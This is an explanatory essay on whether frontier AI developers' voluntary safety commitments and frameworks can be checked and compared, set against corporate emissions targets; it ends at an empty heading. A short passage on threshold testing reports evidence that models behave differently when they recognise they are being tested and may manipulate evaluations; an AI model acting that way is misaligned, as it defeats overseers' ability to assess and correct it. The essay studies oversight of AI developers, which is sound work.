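# Can voluntary AI safety commitments be checked and compared?

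## What have AI developers promised?

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise to address the risks of its AI systems in ways that no law required when it made the promise. Governments began collecting these commitments in 2023, when the general public was already using large AI models through chatbots but few countries had laws written for them. The most important commitments come from frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable models of the time or models close to them. These developers have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, report the test results publicly and protect the models against theft. Many have also promised not to build or release a model if they cannot make it safe enough.

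Some of these promises are joint pledges, in which a government or an industry body brokers one text and many companies sign it. They range from the White House commitments of July 2023 to the White House Accord of September 2026. Other promises are policies that a single company writes for itself. In both cases, whether a company kept its promise and whether that promise matches a competitor's depend heavily on details of wording that the announcements tend to leave out.

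### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden administration. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In short, the companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do, using both their own staff and outside experts;
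2. share information about dangerous abilities, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to run it;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar tools so that users can recognise AI-generated sound and images;
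6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits and the results of safety tests;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. The sixth produces a document, which either exists or doesn't, but it is hard to say what would count as breaking the eighth. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, published at the time by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, lists open-sourcing and principles for deciding whether to release a model among the omissions. A company could therefore run every test on the list, find something alarming, report it and release the model anyway without breaking any of the eight.

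Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", whose examples include GPT-4 and Claude 2. "Current" could mean July 2023 or the day a company releases its next model. Under the first reading, the commitments cover nearly every flagship model released since then, but under the second they cover only those that were more powerful than any existing model when released.

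In September 2023 eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. They signed a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which has the same eight headings but covers models more powerful than the company's own best model so far. Presumably the drafters changed the scope because a firm like Salesforce was unlikely to overtake GPT-4 and would otherwise have had almost nothing to do. Oddly, this means that a Cohere model that trails GPT-4 but beats Cohere's earlier models is covered, but a Meta model in the same position is not, because Meta signed the earlier text. The September drafters also loosened the red-teaming promise, so that companies need to consider the listed dangers only where they are relevant to the model's abilities and use. The White House left these details out of its public announcement,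 *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and wrote only that the companies would test "their AI systems before their release", which a reader would take to mean all of them.

Apple became the sixteenth company to sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground, and the commitments stayed in place when a later administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. But nobody had set up a way to monitor them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, call this a key design flaw,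 since the public had no channel for learning what came of the companies' public promises.

### The G7 code of conduct

The G7 governments issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023 (European Commission, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023). Eight of its eleven actions largely overlap with the White House list. The other three concern risk management policies that organisations should write and disclose, technical standards, and the handling of training data, personal data and intellectual property.

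It is debatable whether the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is a commitment at all. The governments call it voluntary guidance, and most of its verbs are "should" or "are encouraged to". The phrase "organizations commit" appears occasionally, but there is no signature page, only a remark about the kinds of organisation that "may endorse" the text. Some companies publicly supported the code. The start-up Inflection, for example, declared its support in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* and said that the code built on the White House commitments. That statement endorses the code as good advice, but it would be a stretch to hold Inflection to all eleven actions because of it. The governments undertook to propose monitoring tools later.

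### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, went further by including a condition under which a company must stop. The first sixteen signatories, listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), included all seven companies from the White House's July 2023 round, plus Cohere and IBM from the September round. The other seven were xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and China's Zhipu.ai. On 7 February 2025, the UK government added more names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the newcomers as Nvidia,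 Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, which brings the total to twenty.

AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has a copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories reaffirm the White House practices in a list that follows the original headings almost exactly. Samsung and Mistral, for example, therefore made the promise about model weights even though they had never dealt with the White House. The signatories then commit to three outcomes.

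First, the companies promise to identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. Each promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company had adequately reduced it. Each also promises to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of what would cross them, and state what it will do if a model reaches them. In the extreme, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

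The second outcome is internal accountability, under which the signatories promise to assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to achieve the first outcome. The third is transparency. The signatories promise to publish how they are implementing these commitments, to share details they cannot publish with trusted parties such as their home governments, and to explain what part outsiders play in checking their compliance. Each signatory was also to publish a safety framework, including its thresholds, before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

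The stop condition leaves the decision with the company. A signatory goes ahead only if it judges that the remaining risk is below a threshold it set itself. It also decides whether to withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The last commitment is to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the company's risks and conduct, so a company could satisfy it by writing that they don't. The drafters added that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but did not specify who should be able to do so. That provision is about as close as any of the joint pledges comes to requiring that someone be able to check.

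### The Chinese pledges

Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, signed at Seoul. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed their own pledge through China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. AGORA has an English text, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). The signatories made six commitments: to put a named leader and a specialised team in charge of safety, to red-team models before each release or update, to secure training and user data, to secure the infrastructure that models run on, to disclose what models can and cannot do, and to pursue research on frontier risks.

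Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones because the two are so similar. He also notes that the Chinese companies promised more on data and infrastructure, and on safety measures for open-source releases, while the Seoul signatories focused on red lines. The nearest Chinese equivalent to a red line is a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but the companies did not promise to halt if a model falls short of one.

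"Voluntary" may also mean something different in China. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which announced the pledge, is a think tank under the industry ministry, and Singer notes that an earlier pledge from the same alliance contributed to Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that sign the new pledge may therefore reasonably treat it as a sign of future regulation.

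CAICT and several partner institutions presented an updated version in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, under the name of a new umbrella body, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The full text, reposted by the Chinese cybersecurity site Secrss (2025), adds a seventh commitment on international cooperation and a promise to assess and prevent the misuse of frontier systems in high-risk settings. It does not list any companies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. That would be notable, but without a published list, outsiders cannot easily confirm which companies took part.

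### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its models for catastrophic risk and what it will do about the results. OpenAI released its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, before the Seoul deadline (OpenAI, *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments*, 2025). Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks typically make conditional promises. If a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the company will have certain safeguards in place before it goes any further.

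METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a public list of these documents called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By late 2025, the list had entries for twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six Seoul signatories had no entry (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu). The remaining two signatories, IBM and Samsung, are harder to classify. According to an earlier edition of the list, IBM summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

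A company writes its own framework and can rewrite it, unlike a joint pledge. A framework also outlasts any particular model, unlike a system card (or model card), which is the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards. The White House signatories promised roughly this kind of report in their sixth commitment. At Seoul, the companies agreed to set thresholds. Each company defines its thresholds in its framework and reports in the system card whether the model reached one.

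Most of this risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*. Some of these documents now have legal standing in the European Union, under the AI Act, and in California, under SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI.

### Verifiable and comparable

A commitment is verifiable if an outsider with a stated kind of access could establish whether the company kept it. For example, companies promised at Seoul to publish a framework before the Paris summit, and anyone could check their websites when the summit opened. The definition must specify the kind of access because an auditor working inside a company can settle questions that a reader of its website can't.

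Two companies' commitments or results are comparable when they use the same definitions and measures. Suppose two developers each report how many working days outside testers had with the finished model before its release, and both count the days in the same way. If one reports 25 days and the other reports 10, the first gave testers more time. Some of the White House signatories' commitments appear comparable but are not. If Meta and Cohere both announced that they had red-teamed every model in scope, they would be referring to different sets of models.

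A clearly written promise can be verifiable without being comparable, because verifying it requires only evidence that outsiders can get, while comparing it depends on what other companies have promised. In February 2025, OpenAI announced that it planned to publish a revised Preparedness Framework later that year. Anyone could check on 31 December whether it had done so, but the answer wouldn't help rank OpenAI against Google, which had set itself no such date. The Seoul pledge creates the same problem on a larger scale, since each signatory sets its own thresholds. Even if all the thresholds were precise enough for an outsider to test, they could still be set at different levels and measure different things. The duty to publish has this problem too. A reader can confirm that Samsung and xAI each published a document with "framework" or a similar word in the title, but Samsung's is about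 AI on phones and other devices, while xAI's is about managing the risks of a frontier model.

The promise to protect model weights is the opposite case. All seven July signatories promised, in the same words, to limit access to staff whose jobs require it and to run a programme for detecting insider threats, but outsiders cannot observe either measure. When Wang and colleagues searched for public documentation of these measures from all sixteen White House signatories, eleven companies scored zero. Some of the eleven, they point out, largely do not develop models, so the promise hardly applies to them. Others may have a good reason for silence, since a detailed account of their defences would help an attacker. A score of zero therefore does not distinguish poor security from good security that a company keeps private.

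## What makes a safety commitment possible to check?

Before anyone can decide whether a company kept a promise, they have to know exactly what the promise required. That usually means knowing who must act, which models the promise covers, what triggers the duty, what the company must do, by when, what evidence would show that it did so, and which exceptions apply.

One promise that supplies nearly all of them is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic promises to publish Risk Reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify them. The elements are:

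- Who must act: Anthropic.
- Which models: all those it has released to the public, plus any internal model that it has determined could pose certain risks well beyond those in earlier reports.
- Trigger: nothing except the passage of time.
- Action: publish a report that covers a set list of topics, such as test results and safeguards.
- Deadline: every three to six months.
- Evidence: the report, which anyone can read online.
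- Exceptions: Anthropic can redact passages for reasons such as law, trade secrets, public safety or privacy, but must disclose each redaction.

Anyone can check whether a report came out by the deadline. The scope is harder to check because Anthropic itself decides which internal models are risky enough to include, so an outsider might not know whether a report left out a model that belonged in it.

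*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) has separate criteria for whether outsiders can understand what a company's commitments entail and how likely the company is to comply. It makes sense to start with the wording, since nobody can judge compliance with a commitment whose terms are unclear.

### "Must", "should" and "may"

The verb in a commitment determines how strictly it binds the company. "Must" creates a duty, and so does "we will", which companies usually use when writing about themselves. "Should" is advice, so a company that ignores it may be acting unwisely but hasn't broken a commitment. "May" only gives permission, so a company can't breach it.

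Companies often mix these levels within a single document. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that a model needs a safety review before it can move from research to use by staff, and again before wider release. But it adds that its determinations "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group", an internal body. OpenAI could comply with that sentence even if the group never reviewed a decision.

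"Should" can also leave unclear who has the duty. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but doesn't specify who would require it. The most rigorous form of such documentation is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice at the time.

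Even "will" commits a company to very little when a weak verb follows it, as in "will strive" or "will work toward". Anthropic says the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public plan for improving its safeguards, are "not hard commitments", but it promises to grade its progress against them in public. It could therefore miss a goal without breaking a commitment, as long as it reported the miss publicly.

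*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks and found that most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions such as pausing development, where an outsider would most want a firm commitment.

### Four kinds of promise

What a checker needs also depends on the type of promise. Most safety commitments are promises to publish something, follow a process, act if a model reaches a threshold, or keep risk below some level.

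A promise to publish a document is the easiest to check, because a reader needs only the document and any list the company gave in advance of what it would contain. The reader can't tell from the document alone whether the company was candid.

Checking a promise about process requires internal company records or insiders who will talk. Anthropic's first policy, for instance, required it to evaluate its models every three months. In an October 2024 self-review, included in a log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company disclosed that it had finished the latest round of evaluations three days late. An outsider would have had little chance of noticing the delay. Even with a stated interval, the promise was somewhat open to interpretation, since Anthropic called its own definition of the interval ambiguous.

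Checking a company's promise to act when a model reaches a threshold means establishing whether the model reached it and whether the company then acted as promised. The company usually determines whether the threshold was reached, using tests it designed or chose.

A promise to keep risk below a certain level is the hardest to check. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since superseded, Anthropic described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Checking that would require knowing what level is acceptable and estimating the actual risk. Stelling and colleagues think companies should state the level as a probability and severity of harm, but all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining it.

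Waiting to see whether anything goes wrong reveals little about whether a company is keeping a safety commitment. Suppose a company promised to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 1,000, but the actual chance was 1 in 20. It would still have a 95% chance of getting through a given year without a catastrophe, and an outsider couldn't distinguish that year from one in which the company had kept its promise.

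### If-then commitments

The conditional promises in safety frameworks are also called if-then commitments, a name that Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised in 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks published by December 2025, and conditions for halting development in eight.

Stelling and colleagues describe the same structure in risk-management terms. They call the "if" a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for how dangerous the model is, and the "then" a key control indicator, a measurable proxy for how well the protections work. For example, if a model helped novices complete over 30% more of the steps towards a biological weapon than they completed without it, a company might have to block 99.9% of dangerous requests or pause.

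This arrangement is attractive because it lets a company promise expensive protections before it has a valuable model waiting for release, and pay for them only when they are needed.

A company automatically keeps a promise tied to a capability threshold until a model reaches that threshold, which is a drawback for anyone checking the promise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. If a model under development reaches Critical, the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI did not designate any model as Critical until September 2026. In 2025, "not yet tested" would have been a fairer label for this promise than "kept", because the promise had not yet required OpenAI to do anything.

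On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

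It is unclear whether the duty applied during the 25 days between those announcements or only from September. The condition is that a model "reaches" the threshold, and a model can do that before its developer is sure that it has. OpenAI responded before it was certain, whether or not the promise required it to. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%.

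### Three clauses taken apart

The table below applies the seven elements to three real clauses, one vague, one procedural and one conditional. In the vague clause, Anthropic says it "will work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review" of its Risk Reports. In the procedural clause, Anthropic promises to commission a third-party review, "on approximately an annual basis", of whether it followed its policy's main procedural commitments. The conditional clause is OpenAI's promise about models that reach Critical.

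| Element | Vague: work toward external review (Anthropic) | Procedural: yearly compliance review (Anthropic) | Conditional: safeguards at Critical (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What it covers | Risk Reports, and so the models in them | The "main" procedural commitments, which Anthropic doesn't list | Any model under development that reaches Critical |
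| Trigger | None | The passage of time | The model reaches Critical, as judged by OpenAI |
| Action | "Work toward" a practice, with no minimum step | Commission a review by a third party | Put in place safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Deadline | None | About once a year | During development, with no number of days |
| Evidence | A published review would show progress, but its absence wouldn't show a breach | The contract and the reviewer's findings, which Anthropic doesn't promise to publish | OpenAI's announcement shows the trigger, but only details of the safeguards and their test results could show whether they suffice |
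| Exceptions | None stated | None stated | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Can a checker decide it? | No | Yes, with access to Anthropic's records | The trigger, if one accepts OpenAI's finding; the adequacy of the safeguards, only by judgement |

Nothing would count as breaking the vague clause, because Anthropic could commission ten reviews or none and still be working toward the practice. The procedural clause is much more useful. The word "approximately" leaves some leeway, but a reviewer with the right documents could check in an afternoon whether Anthropic had kept the commitment. However, the clause commits Anthropic to less than it might appear to, because Anthropic specifies that the review will look at procedure and "not substantive outcomes".

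Anthropic does back up the vague clause with a firmer minimum. It must complete an external review whenever a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". But a model counts as highly capable only "if we conclude" that it crosses a threshold for automating AI research, and a report counts as significantly redacted only if Anthropic's leadership, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body) decides that it is.

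Some checks limit that discretion. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and could object if the public version hid too much, and the trust can request an external review whether or not the two conditions hold. These checks help people inside the company far more than they help readers of its website.

### Who decides that a model has reached the threshold?

Even a more exact threshold can depend on the company's own judgment. Anthropic has tried to write one for automated research. A model crosses it if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons likely related to automation.

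Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as double the normal rate, or two years of progress in one. In its example, developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and improve their algorithms by a factor of 3, for a combined yearly gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling that rate would mean a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times in one year.

The inputs to this calculation are less clear than the arithmetic. The normal rate is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe once AI is helping. Anthropic also compares the new rate with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also judge it plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, explains much of the change. In July 2026 it added that steady overall progress wouldn't count, even if AI were speeding research up while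 other factors slowed it down. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of this threshold. It also admitted that ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Anthropic sensibly published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model rather than rely on that finding alone, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This replaced a condition that only Anthropic could judge with a document whose existence anyone could check, although Anthropic still had to decide which models were clearly more capable.

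Even a clearly worded commitment can be hard to check, because a test can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. If a model fails to design a working cyberattack, the testers have learned only that their methods didn't bring the ability out. Anthropic found in its 2024 self-review that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated the model was low, which may well be right, but an outsider would have had to trust that judgment.

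A company can choose how this uncertainty affects when its duty begins. If the duty begins when tests show a capability, weak testing delays it. The company can instead commit to act once it can no longer rule the capability out, in which case weak testing should bring the duty forward, because a poor test rules out very little. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August used this second trigger, but the promise in its framework depends on tests showing the capability.

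Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites evidence that recent models do this, and argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs would not solve the problem. The paper's broader conclusions are hypotheses based on one person's ratings, but this worry is widely shared. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always meet its standard on misaligned AI because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". In the worst case, a company could run every test it promised and report the results honestly, and an auditor could confirm this, even though the model was over the threshold throughout.

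### Competitor clauses

Some companies make their promises depend on what other companies do. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, a news article on the 2025 framework, reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To check whether OpenAI had used this exception properly, outsiders would need to know how dangerous the competitor's system was and how good its safeguards were, which they already struggle to determine for OpenAI's own systems.

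In Anthropic's clauses, by contrast, competitors' behaviour triggers duties. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model as needed in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must, for as long as it believes its lead is significant, have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, it must match or exceed their overall standard of protection.

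Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In such a race, these clauses wouldn't require Anthropic to delay, although it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases they don't cover. This is a large gap, since people worried about competitive pressure tend to have this scenario in mind. Earlier versions of the policy didn't have this gap. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, with no mention of what others were doing.

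Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that one company can't control the total risk. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The argument is serious, and a company that accepts it would be wrong to promise an unconditional pause. But every company in a race could make the same argument at once. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively over time.

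Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know whether one of its scenarios applies. But if it judges the industry's overall risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers, it promises to explain in its Risk Report how the comparison affected the decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. A reader could check that the explanation exists, but not whether Anthropic was right about its competitors.

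### Should the wording be precise?

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping some of their wording loose. Researchers are still working out how to measure dangerous capabilities, and a threshold that looks sensible one year may be irrelevant the next. METR quotes Microsoft as saying it uses qualitative thresholds because they "offer important flexibility across different models and contexts". Anthropic used to list required controls for future levels of capability, but came to find these lists "overly rigid" and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make for safety. A bad rule is also much easier to drop before it becomes law, and Wildeford's February 2025 essay *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* adds that voluntary promises let companies find out which practices work before governments require them.

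Anthropic's late evaluations are a small piece of evidence for this view. The company found that the three-month deadline led its teams to test more often but less thoroughly, and said the three extra days had improved the results. It then extended the interval to six months. If the deadline was making the tests worse, holding Anthropic to it would have been a mistake.

A company cannot break a promise that has no decision rule, meaning a stated way of telling whether the company has kept it. Such a promise gives the company no reason to do anything it wouldn't have done anyway. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work. Wildeford, who is sympathetic to voluntary promises, points out that companies can withdraw from them whenever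 they like with few immediate consequences. If the wording is vague, a company can avoid changing its behavior without withdrawing.

I think the two sides disagree less than it seems, because most of the case for flexibility concerns thresholds and safeguards, where the science is immature. It doesn't apply to who makes a decision, when they must make it, or whether they must publish their reasons. A company could leave "acceptable risk" undefined and still promise that a named executive will decide whether each new model meets the standard and publish the reasoning within 30 days. Outsiders could then tell whether the company had made a decision, and challenge that decision, though they couldn't tell from this alone whether it was right.

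Even a precisely worded commitment can be hard to check. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a trial waiting period. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new model before using it for research into the capabilities of the next. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that safety work is exempt and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capabilities. Outsiders also can't see when the 14 days begin. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's computing records could probably check the dates, but would still need a rule for distinguishing safety work from capabilities work.

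Commitments might be easier to check if they used a shared number. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to set common limits using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Developers would agree not to go below some limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring what their models do. On OpenAI's main dataset, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

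Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different datasets, that perplexity doesn't correspond neatly to performance on particular tasks, and that a model can become more capable by reasoning at greater length without its perplexity changing. Outsiders also can't reproduce OpenAI's figures, because they come from its private code. If OpenAI published the code, developers could train on it, and a low perplexity might then mean only that a model had already seen the code.

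## How do safety commitments differ from emissions targets?

Companies were setting voluntary emissions targets long before they made commitments about frontier AI. An emissions target is a pledge to cut greenhouse gas emissions by a stated amount between a base year and a target year. Jones's *Emission Impossible*, a report for the business research group The Conference Board, found that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025. These targets are in principle far easier to check than most AI safety commitments, because a company's emissions can be compared with the number it promised. Even so, many companies miss their targets or stop mentioning them, and hardly anyone notices.

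### How an emissions target works

Companies measure emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Greenhouse gases differ in how much heat they trap, so accountants convert each one into the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect over a set period, usually 100 years. A tonne of methane counts as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard set of accounting rules, sorts a company's emissions into three scopes:

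- Scope 1 covers direct emissions from things the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and vehicles.
- Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that the company buys.
- Scope 3 covers everything else in the supply chain and beyond, in 15 categories that run from suppliers' factories to customers using the product and throwing it away.

An emissions target means little until the company specifies which scopes it covers. A maker of petrol cars could halve its Scope 1 and 2 emissions without reducing the exhaust emissions of the cars it sells. Those exhaust emissions make up 80 to 90% of such a company's footprint, according to *Evolution of corporate climate targets* (Day, Fraser and colleagues, 2025).

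The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) is a charity that checks whether companies' emissions targets are ambitious enough to fit with global climate goals. More than 11,000 companies have set targets this way, according to *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (Watson, 2026). The SBTi has traditionally approved targets without verifying what companies did afterwards. *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (Hans and Mooldijk, 2026) notes that the new version of the standard, released in June 2026, is the first under which the SBTi will also verify companies' progress.

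Under SBTi's new net-zero standard, companies set five-year targets and are assessed at the end of each cycle. Larger companies, mostly in richer countries, must also have a third party confirm the figures they use (SBTi, *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Main Changes Document*, 2026). The standard takes effect on 31 January 2027, and companies can submit targets under the old one for a year after that, so the first assessment results are probably years away.

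### Two calculations

Suppose a company emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2020 and pledges to halve that by 2030. If it cut emissions by the same amount each year, they would fall by 5,000 tonnes a year and reach 75,000 in 2025. If it reports 83,000 tonnes that year, it is 8,000 tonnes behind. It then has to cut 33,000 tonnes by 2030, or 6,600 a year.

The company hasn't broken its promise in 2025, because it never promised to cut emissions at a steady rate. It might be planning to replace its dirtiest furnace in 2028. But anyone can see how far it is behind a steady pace and how much faster it now has to cut emissions, and in 2030 a single number, its emissions that year, will show whether it kept its promise.

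The calculation changes if the company promises to cut its emissions intensity, meaning its emissions per unit of revenue or output. Suppose it starts with emissions of 100,000 tonnes and revenue of $100 million, or 1,000 tonnes per million dollars. Ten years later, it has halved its intensity to 500 tonnes per million dollars, but its revenue has tripled to $300 million. It has kept its promise even though its total emissions are 500 × 300 = 150,000 tonnes, 50% more than when it started.

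Targets for total emissions can also mislead. Day and colleagues point out that they make shrinking companies look good, whatever those companies have done about the climate. They also make a fast-growing company look bad, even if its products replace dirtier ones.

AI developers can run into the same problem when they report safety results as rates. If a developer halves the share of dangerous requests that its chatbot answers, but usage triples and the mix of requests stays the same, the chatbot will answer 50% more dangerous requests in total.

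### Point by point

The table compares the terms of the Seoul commitments and the companies' own safety frameworks with the usual terms of a target to cut total tonnes of emissions.

| | Emissions target | AI safety commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | No common unit; each company sets its own thresholds |
| Baseline | Emissions in the base year | Usually none, though some tests compare people working with and without the model |
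| Deadline | The target year | Sometimes a date, but often whenever a model reaches a threshold |
| Partial progress | A 40% cut is four fifths of a 50% cut | Rarely measurable |
| Adding up across companies | Possible, with care to avoid counting a tonne twice | Not possible in any agreed way |
| What the company promises | An outcome | Mostly conduct, plus some promises to keep risk below a level |

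Companies' emissions can be added together because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined 1,041 companies with targets for 2020 and put their combined Scope 1 (direct) emissions that year at 2.5 billion tonnes, about 5% of the world's total. Scope 3 emissions, which include those from a company's supply chain, are harder to add up because a steelmaker's direct emissions are also counted by every carmaker that buys its steel, but an accountant can correct for this double counting.

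Risks from AI don't add up the way emissions do. When two developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is just under 2% if the risks are independent, but 1% if both developers would fail in exactly the same circumstances. The danger from one company's model also depends on which other models are available. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon adds less risk if a competitor has already released an equally capable one for anyone to download.

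A company can also come close to meeting a safety commitment and still provide little of the promised protection against a persistent attacker. Suppose it promises safeguards that block 99.9% of dangerous requests, but its actual safeguards block only 90%. If each attempt has an independent chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once against the promised safeguards, and is almost certain to succeed against the actual ones.

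### Could AI risk have a unit?

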